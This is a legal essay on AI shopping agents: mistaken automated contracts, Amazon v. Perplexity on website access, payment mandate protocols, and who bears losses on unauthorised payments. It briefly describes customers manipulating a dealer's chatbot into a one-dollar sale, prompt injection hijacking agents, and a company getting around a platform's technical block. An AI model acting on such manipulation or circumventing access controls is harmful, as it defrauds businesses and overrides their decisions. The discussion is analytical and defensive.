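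Section 10, in the version published by the State of Minnesota (2000), protects individuals only if they promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and have not used or benefited from the goods. A shop cannot remove this protection in its terms. Where section 10 gives no protection, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

The rule's wording covers only the customer's own errors. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, suggest that it also helps when a customer's AI agent makes the mistake, for instance by buying 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The wording does not support this, because the customer in their example gave the agent the right instruction. A court could stretch the rule by treating the agent's error as the customer's, as it might if the agent is only a tool. Even then, a shop with a confirmation page could argue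 that it had offered a chance to correct the order and the agent had clicked past it.

Section 10 does give some help to companies that have agreed on a way to catch errors. Suppose the hotel and its towel supplier agree that every order will state the quantity twice and that the supplier's system will compare the two figures. A fault changes one figure from 400 to 4,000, but the supplier has turned the comparison off. If the hotel followed the agreed procedure and the comparison would have caught the error, the hotel can avoid the order.

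Most errors by a user's own AI agent therefore fall under the general American law of mistake. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a mistaken party must show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract, that it had a material and harmful effect on the bargain, and that the party did not bear the risk of it. The party must also show either that the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcement would be unconscionable.

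In one hypothetical case, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent added a note to the booking that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas, the hotel would arguably have a reason, at least if someone on its staff would ordinarily read the note. It isn't clear whether customers now bear the risk of such errors simply by using AI agents they know to be unreliable. If they do, the law of mistake will rarely help them.

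### Counterparties who exploit an AI agent

The answer should be easier when the other side caused the error on purpose. A customer who talks a car dealer's chatbot into "agreeing" to sell a new car for one dollar knows the dealer does not mean to sell at that price. A court might find that there was no genuine offer to accept. If it did find a contract, the customer's knowledge would normally make the contract void at common law, and would also satisfy the American requirement. *Quoine* is no obstacle, because the customer was following the conversation and the court does not have to work out what a programmer was thinking.

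The dealer's case is weakened by its choice to let a chatbot talk to the public when customers have been tricking chatbots for years. But a risk of honest misunderstandings is different from a risk of deliberate manipulation, and there is little reason to reward the person doing the manipulating. Even if the dealer was careless, it did not thereby agree to whatever terms a customer could trick the chatbot into offering.

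Exploitation is harder to identify when the price is merely good. If the customer had falsely told the chatbot that the manager had approved a 30% discount, the dealer could rely on misrepresentation. If the customer had simply kept asking for a better price and got 10% off, the dealer should honour it, because haggling is a normal way to buy a car. The same goes for a buyer who notices that a seller's AI agent always gives in at the third offer, because negotiating poorly is not a mistake about the terms.

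### Agreeing on what counts as unexpected

Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by defining "unexpected outcome" in their contract. The draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner for the European Law Institute offer three definitions to choose from.

Suppose the bakery chain sticks to its approved ordering program, and its contract with the flour supplier lets the program order up to ten tonnes at a time. The bakery usually orders two tonnes and has set the program's limit at three. One night the program orders nine. The definitions lead to different results for this order and for the *Quoine* trades:

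| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Nine tonnes of flour | The *Quoine* trades |
|---|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Expected, because the contract allows ten tonnes | Probably expected, because the exchange's rules provided for forced purchases at the best available price |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the system and its purposes | Probably unexpected, because it is far above the usual order | Unexpected, because the price was about 250 times the market rate |
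| departs from the limits or aims that the user set in line with the contract | Unexpected, because the bakery's limit was three tonnes | Hard to apply, because the exchange ran the system that bought the ether |

The first definition gives the supplier the most certainty, because the supplier can read the contract but cannot see the bakery's settings. However, the parties have to think of the right limits beforehand, and nobody at the exchange seems to have thought of a maximum price. The second is closest to article 8 and would cover more of the errors that people fail to foresee, but it would also lead to more arguments about what was reasonable. The third makes the supplier bear the consequences of a limit it may never have heard of, so a careful supplier should accept it only if the bakery discloses its settings.

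The parties also have to decide what happens after an unexpected outcome. In one version of the draft, the user is released automatically. In another, the user must promptly object, and the two sides then review the order together and may agree to drop it. The other two versions require prompt notice from a user who does not want to be bound, and under the stricter one, a user who does not give prompt notice is bound. The stricter version seems the most sensible for goods whose price changes quickly.

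### Certainty in automated markets

Without a deadline, a right to escape can let a party see how the market moves before deciding whether to keep the deal. A company whose agent unexpectedly buys 500 tonnes of copper could wait a week, keep the copper if the price rises and plead a malfunction if it falls. Meanwhile, the seller may have bought replacement stock or made other deals that depend on the sale. Traders who cannot tell which of their contracts will be upheld will charge more or trade less.

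Holding people to their systems' trades also encourages them to take care. Quoine forgot to update a program after a password change, had its alert switched off and let customers spend bitcoin they did not have. Fixing any of these faults might have prevented the trades or greatly reduced the loss. Yet Lord Mance pointed out that a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same breakdown without any carelessness. Even when someone is careless, a loss of more than 3,000 bitcoin is far out of proportion to a forgotten update, and the matching gain went to a firm that had done nothing to earn it.

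Strict enforcement has another drawback when AI agents trade with each other. If companies can keep whatever their agents win from malfunctions in other people's systems, they have a reason to deploy agents that are good at finding them. The majority's rule stops a programmer who sets out to exploit malfunctions, but not one whose learning system happens to discover how.

German law offers a compromise. A party can escape a contract for mistake, Fu explains, but must compensate the other side for losses from justifiably relying on it. The other side can lose that compensation if it knew or should have known of the mistake. An innocent flour supplier would recover the cost of a wasted delivery, but a customer who tricked a chatbot would get nothing.

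For organised markets, the exchange's own rules are a better solution than any of these doctrines. An exchange can announce that it will cancel trades priced more than a certain percentage away from the market if someone reports them within, say, an hour, so everyone knows in advance which trades are safe. UNCITRAL wrote article 8 to preserve such rules, and Quoine could probably have cancelled the trades if it had written a clear cancellation rule and properly told its users about it.

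AI agents that find each other on the open web usually have no shared rulebook, so their users depend on the general law. A court could let a user out of a deal when anyone who looked at it would have seen the error, the user reported the error promptly, and no third party had yet relied on the deal. A right that narrow would have covered the *Quoine* trades, and honest traders would lose very little certainty. The user would not always get their property back, since they may have no way to reverse a cryptocurrency transfer made over a blockchain.

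## Whether a website can refuse a user's AI agent

An AI agent can place an order only if it can reach the shop's website, and some shops want to keep agents out even when a customer has given them permission to shop. *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, which Amazon filed in November 2025, is the first case in which a US federal appeals court has dealt with that conflict.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

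Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. It runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome and Safari do, but it also has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer logs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to buy a pack of batteries. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the system handles such requests:

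1. The browser asks Amazon's server for a page and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, along with what the customer asked for.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which then contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping without contacting Amazon's servers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges found the clearest description of this in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with four other organisations in support of Perplexity.

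Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text, the user-agent string. Amazon wanted Comet to use a string showing when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Perplexity declined. Amazon complained that Perplexity was passing Comet off as Google Chrome.

Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026) reports that, according to Amazon, the company put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon formally demanded on 31 October that Perplexity stop. Perplexity replied with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation", and Amazon sued four days after its demand.

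### The ban on unauthorised access

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking. Breaking it can be a crime, and victims can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information that way. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon added a claim under a similar California statute, which defines access more broadly.

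The federal act does not specify whose authorisation counts when a customer has an account on a company's computer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered this in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on different social networks. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to promote itself to their friends. Facebook blocked its internet addresses and sent it a letter telling it to stop, but Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on.

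The court held that the users' permission was arguably enough at first, but not after Facebook expressly withdrew its own. The judges compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then enters the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban that person from the building, whatever the friend has agreed to. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if its users had allowed that access.

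Perplexity seemed to be in much the same position. Its users had given the Assistant access to their accounts, Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, and Perplexity had got around a technical block.

### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. She thought the question was close, but on her reading the customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. She found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon".

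The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way (Ticong, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). But the Ninth Circuit suspended the order the following week, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

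*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a post by the lawyer Kieran McCarthy, criticised the district court for ignoring what was new about the case. Power Ventures had used people's accounts to advertise itself, whereas the Assistant was doing its user's shopping. McCarthy thought the judge should have asked whether an AI agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant.

### Why the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction

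At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy close to the one in *Power Ventures*. Stockopedia quotes him as saying that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

On 4 August 2026, three judges lifted the injunction against Perplexity because they concluded that it had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. They therefore did not decide whether a customer's permission should prevail over Amazon's refusal.

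Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, began with the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), under which "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one. He reasoned that Perplexity's servers did not enter Amazon's system, because they never communicated with it directly. The customer entered it with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not also enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant could not be liable either, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person".

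That phrase is the best-known part of the decision, but the court's more important step was to decide that the customer was the one using the tool. The phrase does not settle the case by itself, because "whoever" includes companies such as Perplexity, and a company can break into a rival's database by using a program.

That step is open to argument. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity's servers direct what the Assistant does on the site. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address, but Safari doesn't choose which batteries to buy. On the other hand, if a Perplexity employee had told the customer over the phone which buttons to press, few people would say the employee had entered Amazon's computers. The Assistant falls between these two examples, because the customer chooses the task but doesn't have to press the buttons.

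The judges had a more persuasive reason for caution, which was that the same words in the statute also define a crime. Under the rule of lenity, American courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was violating the statute, its customers might also be committing a crime by helping it gain access. The court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for using an AI agent to shop in their own accounts.

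*Power Ventures* did not control the result, because most of its analysis concerned authorisation rather than access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* also distinguishes the case on its facts, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. Perplexity's best precedent, a 2022 ruling about a BrandTotal browser extension, did not fit well either, because the extension only collected data that Meta, Facebook's owner, had already sent to the user, whereas the Assistant clicks and makes purchases.

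The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. Amazon's evidence of harm did not help it much. Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company alleged, according to HaystackID, an electronic evidence company. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the court also doubted that poor choices by the Assistant would hurt Amazon, since customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen.

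### How far the ruling goes

The court decided only what "access" means under the two statutes, as applied to the Assistant on the evidence so far. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon had asked for a preliminary injunction, so the judges considered only whether it was likely to win. The case went back to the district court.

The result could be different if the agent's browser runs in the AI company's data centre, as many do. If such an agent buys the batteries, the company's computers contact Amazon's directly, and the company may well be the one gaining access. WSGR Data Advisor sensibly advises AI companies to keep their own servers from connecting to the websites their agents visit. Still, it seems odd for legality to depend on where the browser runs, since the customer's instruction and the order would be the same either way.

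The court also left Amazon free to bring claims outside the hacking statutes. One possibility is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's belongings, including computers. In California, the owner must show that the interference harmed the computer or its operation. The state's Supreme Court rejected a claim over unwanted emails in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) because the emails had caused no such harm. An agent that loads a few product pages would rarely cause such harm either.

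Amazon may have a better claim for interference with its contracts. If customers have promised not to use outside agents, and Perplexity knows this but encourages them to use one anyway, Amazon could argue that Perplexity is causing them to break their promise. Amazon would still need to prove a loss.

In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control how customers use the site. A rule against agents can bind customers who have validly agreed to it. Such a rule gives Amazon much of what it sought under the hacking statutes, but its claim would be against its own customers.

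The legal scholar Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue a customer under the hacking statutes if the customer is the one accessing Amazon, in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The journalist Mike Masnick, whom HaystackID discusses, expects frustrated platforms to pursue users, as record companies once sued people who shared music.

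The risk of a hacking claim against an ordinary customer seems low. In *Van Buren*, a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose. The court did not settle whether a contract can limit access, but *Power Ventures* had already held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to establish liability. A customer who logs in with a valid password and lets an agent use the site therefore has a good defence. Someone who returns under a false name after Amazon has closed their account has a much weaker one.

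A claim for breach of contract is more plausible, but the damages for one pack of batteries would be tiny, and blocking the agent is cheaper than suing. The claim could also be hard to prove, because much of the record of what the agent did may be on the servers of the AI company, which might not be a party to the lawsuit.

### Amazon turns to its contracts

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

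On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. It alleged that evidence from servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This could matter because the August ruling depended on how the servers communicate. If Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, the ruling would protect Perplexity much less.

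The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message that its access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Constantin notes that both the message and the amended complaint rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

### The case for letting users delegate

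The simplest argument for the user is that delegation is a way of using one's own rights. A customer may search Amazon, compare products and order one. If she asks her brother to do this for her at her computer, the purchase is still hers, and it is hard to see what Amazon has lost. Perplexity similarly argued on appeal that an agent sent to shop acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

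This argument can justify only as much access as the customer has. A gym member can wear headphones that suggest exercises but usually can't send a friend to use the membership, because the gym agreed to admit only the member. An AI agent is like the headphones when it reads out product reviews and more like the friend when it logs in without the customer present. It needs the customer's permission in either case, but whether that permission is enough depends on what Amazon agreed to when it opened the account.

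The economic argument is stronger. Comparing coffee machine prices at ten shops might take a person two hours, and few people would do that to save £15. An agent can do it for very little money. If enough customers use agents, shops that charge more than their rivals will lose the sales they now make because few customers compare prices.

Users may need this legal right even if AI companies can offer to pay for access. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a right would end up with whoever valued it most, regardless of who held it at first. On that view, if Comet were worth more to its users than it cost Amazon, Perplexity could offer Amazon a price that left everyone better off. But Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, so it may prefer to keep a competitor out. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity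 accused Amazon of doing this. The customers who would benefit from a deal also take no part in the negotiations.

Giving customers the right to delegate would not solve this if they could sign it away. Amazon could ban agents for all customers through its standard terms, without negotiating with each one. For the right to be useful, a statute would have to stop companies from removing it by contract.

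A 2015 EU directive on payment services requires banks to let licensed payment companies use a customer's online account if the customer agrees. Those companies must identify themselves to the bank, which can block them if it has good evidence of fraud or unauthorised access. Online shops have no similar duty to admit shopping agents.

Civil liberties groups supporting Perplexity also argued, in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that a broad reading of the hacking statutes would discourage journalists and researchers, who often use automated tools to study websites whose owners would rather they didn't. This is a good argument against making unwanted access a crime, but it doesn't show that a shop has to admit every agent.

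### The case for letting websites refuse

Security is the platform's most sympathetic argument. An agent inside a customer's account can reach saved cards, addresses and past orders, and a hidden instruction on a web page might hijack the agent. The platform may then have to handle refunds and complaints, although it didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it.

Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because Meta keeps them in secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them.

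These concerns justify conditions on agents more easily than a complete ban. A shop could require agents to identify themselves, limit how fast they load pages, and ask the customer to confirm large orders. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so Perplexity had a reason to keep Comet's Assistant unidentified, even if identification would make everyone safer. A duty to identify agents would work better if shops also needed a good reason to refuse them.

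Advertising is a less sympathetic reason for refusing agents, but probably an important one. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an AI agent has little reason to choose a product because it is sponsored. Amazon also told reporters that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and show customers products without regard to their shopping history. But shoppers never promised to look at advertisements. Someone who ignores them and buys the cheapest batteries does nothing wrong, and an agent instructed to do the same is hard to distinguish from that shopper. If agents greatly reduced advertising income, Amazon might raise its fees or prices, and customers who shop without agents could then be paying for those who use them.

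The broadest argument is that businesses can generally choose whom they deal with. An Amazon spokesperson argued that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app lists the restaurant's menu under its own brand and handles the delivery. A user of Perplexity's Comet has an Amazon account, pays Amazon and receives the parcel from Amazon, so Perplexity comes between the user and Amazon much less.

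Still, a website does not normally need a good reason to refuse. American competition law rarely forces even a dominant company to deal with a rival. Publishers also want to control automated visitors to their sites, and their trade association, News/Media Alliance (2026), filed a brief supporting Amazon. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, which suggests that Amazon objects to more than how Muse or Comet behaves.

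The best compromise would apply hacking law only to people who break in, let websites set and enforce reasonable conditions on agents, and give agents a right of access only to services that people can't easily do without. The case for that right is much stronger for a bank account or a public benefits portal than for a shop selling batteries, which customers can usually buy elsewhere.

### Entering the shop and being served

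A shop need not sell anything to a customer's agent, even if the agent may lawfully enter its website. Under the hacking statutes, Comet's users are much like Hohfeld's guest with the shrimp salad. They may shop with the Assistant if they can, but those statutes do not require Amazon to make it possible. Amazon can redesign its pages, add tests that only humans are likely to pass, or block the Assistant outright, as it did with Muse without needing a court's permission.

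A website can also refuse an agent's order at the checkout. An online order is usually only an offer to buy. Under Amazon's British terms, for example, Amazon accepts an order only when it dispatches the goods. If Leila's agent orders the £185 coffee machine and Amazon notices the agent before dispatch, Amazon can normally cancel the order. Leila gets her money back but has no right to the machine. Discrimination law prevents shops from refusing customers because of their race, for example, but using an AI agent is not a protected characteristic.

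An agent that breaks the shop's rules can still make a valid purchase. If Amazon dispatches the coffee machine and learns a week later that an agent ordered it, Amazon has already accepted Leila's offer. She has to pay, and Amazon can't demand the machine back just because its terms banned agents. It may have a claim against her for breaking those terms, and it may close her account if the contract allows, but neither cancels the sale. Amazon might be able to cancel the sale if the agent lied about being human and the lie amounted to misrepresentation.

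A shop that wants to admit some agents and refuse others can't rely on the user-agent string alone, because any program can copy it. Before dispatching a £185 coffee machine, the shop also needs evidence of which customer sent the agent and what that customer allowed it to buy.

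## How delegated authority is proved and who bears payment losses

A customer's password is poor evidence of what the customer has authorised an AI agent to do, so payment companies want customers to sign a mandate, a digital record of that authorisation. The shop and the customer's bank can check it before any money moves, and a court can read it afterwards.

Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards. The alliance is developing common standards from AP2 and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

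### How a mandate works

Suppose Nadia wants a limited-edition pair of gold trainers and will pay up to $200, but she'll be asleep when they go on sale. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains sample data for much the same purchase, which would go as follows:

1. Nadia's agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists the shoes and the shops she will accept. The payment mandate gives the maximum price and the shops the agent may pay. Both name a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key.
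2. An ordinary screen with no language model behind it, for example in a wallet app, shows Nadia both mandates. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs them.
3. When the shoes go on sale, the agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed description of it with the final price, $199.
4. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for that exact basket. AP2 calls Nadia's pair "open" and the agent's pair "closed".
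5. The company that holds Nadia's card details, which could be her bank or a digital wallet, checks the signatures on the payment mandates and compares the price and the shop with her limits. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it matches Nadia's list. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.
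7. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

If Nadia is awake, she can skip the open mandates and sign for the final basket herself.

The checks must run on conventional code, even if the shop or the bank uses AI agents elsewhere. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker, including Nadia's own. An attacker might still steer her agent to the worse of two shops on her list. But the agent can't pay $900, or pay a shop she never listed, as long as the other companies do their checks. A company that finds a limit it doesn't understand must reject the mandate, and the shop can then ask Nadia to approve the basket herself.

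To protect Nadia's privacy, AP2 shows the shop what she is buying and the card company what she is paying. Both sets of records contain the same hash, a short code computed from the basket's contents, so that someone can match them later. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's core specification, says the matched records can be evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". It doesn't cover how long companies must keep the records or how to decide a dispute. It also has no automatic way for a bank to obtain the checkout mandate, so a bank handling Nadia's complaint may know what her agent spent but not what she asked for.

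### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular key was used to sign a particular text and that the text hasn't changed since, but it doesn't prove that the purchase is what the user meant.

In AP2, the agent writes the mandate. If Nadia asked for "the gold ones" and the agent listed the wrong model, her only protection is to notice the mistake on the approval screen, and people approve many screens without reading them. AP2's FAQ presents signed mandates as the answer to agents that "hallucinate" a purchase. That claim is fair for mistakes the agent makes after Nadia signs, but much less fair for mistakes in the text she signs.

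A broad mandate proves even less. In an example from TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a user allows an agent to spend up to $500 with travel companies, and it books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the price is within the limit and the airline has done nothing wrong. The mandate shows that the user authorised the amount, but it doesn't specify a flight.

A signature's value as evidence also depends on whose key made it. AP2 allows the user to sign with a credential from an issuer such as a bank, or the company that supplies the agent to sign with its own key after showing the user the screen. A shop that accepts the company's signature is relying on the company's word that Nadia agreed. If Nadia later has a dispute with the company, that signature is weak evidence against her because the company made it.

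AP2 puts the $200 limit in the payment mandate, which the shop may never see. If the card company's check failed to stop the agent from paying $260, the shop could argue, as it might under the rules on apparent authority, that a limit it didn't know about shouldn't affect the sale.

### Withdrawing permission

AP2 relies mostly on expiry times to end an agent's permission. It recommends that open mandates last only as long as the task requires, and its sample mandates expire after an hour. It also recommends that shopping agents let users see and manage their active mandates.

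A user who withdraws a mandate before it expires has no procedure for notifying every shop and card company. If Nadia cancels in her agent's app and the app works properly, the agent will stop. If an attacker controls the agent, cancelling there may not stop it, and she would do better to call her card company, which can refuse to release a token. A shop that sees a valid, unexpired mandate and doesn't know it was cancelled is much like the supplier who takes an order from a company's buyer without knowing that the company has dismissed him.

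### When agents delegate to other agents

AP2 does not yet cover an agent that passes part of its job to another agent. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a system for such chains, in which each delegation must be narrower than the one before. The agent at the end has only the authority that every grant along the chain allows. If G₁ is the user's grant and Gₙ is the last one, then:

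authority at the end = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. Say Nadia lets a travel agent program book flights and hotels for up to $3,000 until Friday. That program then lets a second one book hotels and concert tickets for up to $2,000 until Sunday. The second program may therefore only book hotels, for up to $2,000 until Friday. It can't buy concert tickets because Nadia never allowed the first program to buy them.

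If Nadia withdraws her grant, the overlap is empty and every program below loses its authority. That works only if someone checks her grant again at each purchase. Ibrahim and Li criticise OAuth, a widely used standard for giving apps access to accounts, because its access tokens don't change after they are issued. They propose checking the whole chain at every request, along with conditions such as whether an employee's agent is running inside the company's network.

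The overlap rule applies to each purchase separately, so it can fail to enforce a limit on total spending. Suppose Nadia's main program splits the $3,000 travel budget between a flight agent and a hotel agent and caps each at $2,000. If the flight agent spends $1,900 and the hotel agent spends $1,800, each purchase passes because it is within both the agent's own cap and Nadia's $3,000 limit, but the total is $3,700. The two caps would allow a total of up to $4,000.

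Caps of $1,500 each would prevent this, but they would also block a $1,900 flight with a $900 hotel, which Nadia can afford. A shared running total works better. Once the flight agent has spent $1,900, only $1,100 remains, and the system refuses the $1,800 hotel. The system must also check the balance and set the money aside in a single step. Otherwise, both agents could check at the same moment, find $3,000 available, and go ahead.

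AP2's budget limit counts earlier payments, but separately for each mandate, so two mandates for $2,000 would have separate totals. If the agents also used cards from different companies, neither company could see the whole amount. Nadia would need to send all the payments through one company that tracks the total, or rely on her main program to track it.

### Recording the terms an agent accepts

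AP2 records what the user allowed, but it doesn't establish the shop's terms of sale. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, and the legal technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to establish those terms.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes the protocol as an open standard for finding terms before a deal and proving them afterwards. The buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms, computes their hash and compares it with the one the seller has quoted. The hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the seller later produces a different document, its hash won't match the one in the payment record.

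*Appendix A* of the draft Legal Context Protocol standard illustrates the protocol's four levels with a company's purchasing agent buying an online service. At the first level, the seller publishes its terms at a known address. The second level adds the hash, the third adds the buyer's signed acceptance, and the fourth adds a forum for disputes, a returns process and contact details. In the third-level example, the purchase would commit the company to spending $25,000 over a year. The company lets the agent sign alone only below $10,000, so a person reads the terms and approves the deal before the agent signs.

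The American Arbitration Association says the Legal Context Protocol is "not a checkpoint" and does not block deals, although PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reported that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. In the $25,000 example, the buyer's own policy stops the agent. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* recommends human review above a threshold but leaves the buyer to set and enforce that threshold, so a buyer that sets none has only a record of what its agent signed.

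The draft also goes too far in describing a digital signature on verified terms as impossible to repudiate. The key's owner can still argue that an attacker stole it or hijacked the agent. The association is more careful and accepts that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". A court would still have to decide whether the agent's acceptance bound its user.

### American rules on unauthorised payments

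When an American consumer's agent overspends, who pays depends partly on the kind of card, even if the record is perfect. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments. The limit is $50 for credit cards. For a lost or stolen debit card, it is $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, and usually $500 after that. Someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

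Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by anyone the consumer gave the card or access code to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The consumer therefore bears the whole loss if such a person, for example a family member or co-worker in the official commentary, exceeds the permission they were given.

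So if Nadia gives an agent her debit card details with a $200 limit and it spends $900, she will probably have to bear the loss. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* reads the regulation this way too. The exclusion refers to a "person", and software isn't one. But the bank could answer that the agent was Nadia's tool, so she made the payment herself, or that she gave access to the company that runs it. Her best protection is to tell the bank as soon as she wants the agent to stop, because under the exclusion that notice ends her responsibility for later payments.

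Nadia has a better argument if an attacker hijacked the agent. The commentary treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief got the card or code through fraud or robbery. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page hasn't taken her card details, and the bank would say that the payment still came from the software she trusted. But she would have to pay for a family member's spending because she chose to trust that person, and she never chose to trust the attacker. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which helps shops contest disputed payments, notes that regulators have not yet applied either regulation's definition to AI agents.

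For credit cards, Regulation Z also counts implied and apparent authority, so a payment may be authorised even if it exceeds a limit Nadia set privately. Credit card customers can separately dispute goods the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This helps if the shop sent the wrong size, but not if the agent ordered the wrong size. TinyFish expects some customers to use that complaint anyway when they dislike what their agent chose, because it is the closest option on the form.

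In PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney argues that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes sense when an agent exceeds a spending limit, because the provider can fix the fault and a signed mandate makes the breach easy to prove. The rule is harder to apply to a vague instruction such as "find me something good".

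### The European rules

Under the 2015 EU directive on payment services, a payment is authorised only if the customer agreed to it in the form arranged with the bank. If the customer denies agreeing to it, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment and that its systems worked properly. A record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the customer agreed. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer who has agreed to a series of payments can withdraw that consent, and any later payment is then unauthorised.

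These rules give a mandate's limits more legal weight than Regulation E does. If a bank in France has agreed to accept open mandates and pays €900 on a mandate limited to €200, the customer can argue that she never consented to that payment. But if a hijacked agent buys €180 of gift cards that the mandate allows, the bank will argue that she consented to the purchase by giving the mandate.

A customer may have to bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment if she was grossly negligent with her security details. A bank might argue that typing a banking password into an unknown agent was grossly negligent. It would have a much weaker case against a customer who used a token the bank had issued for agents.

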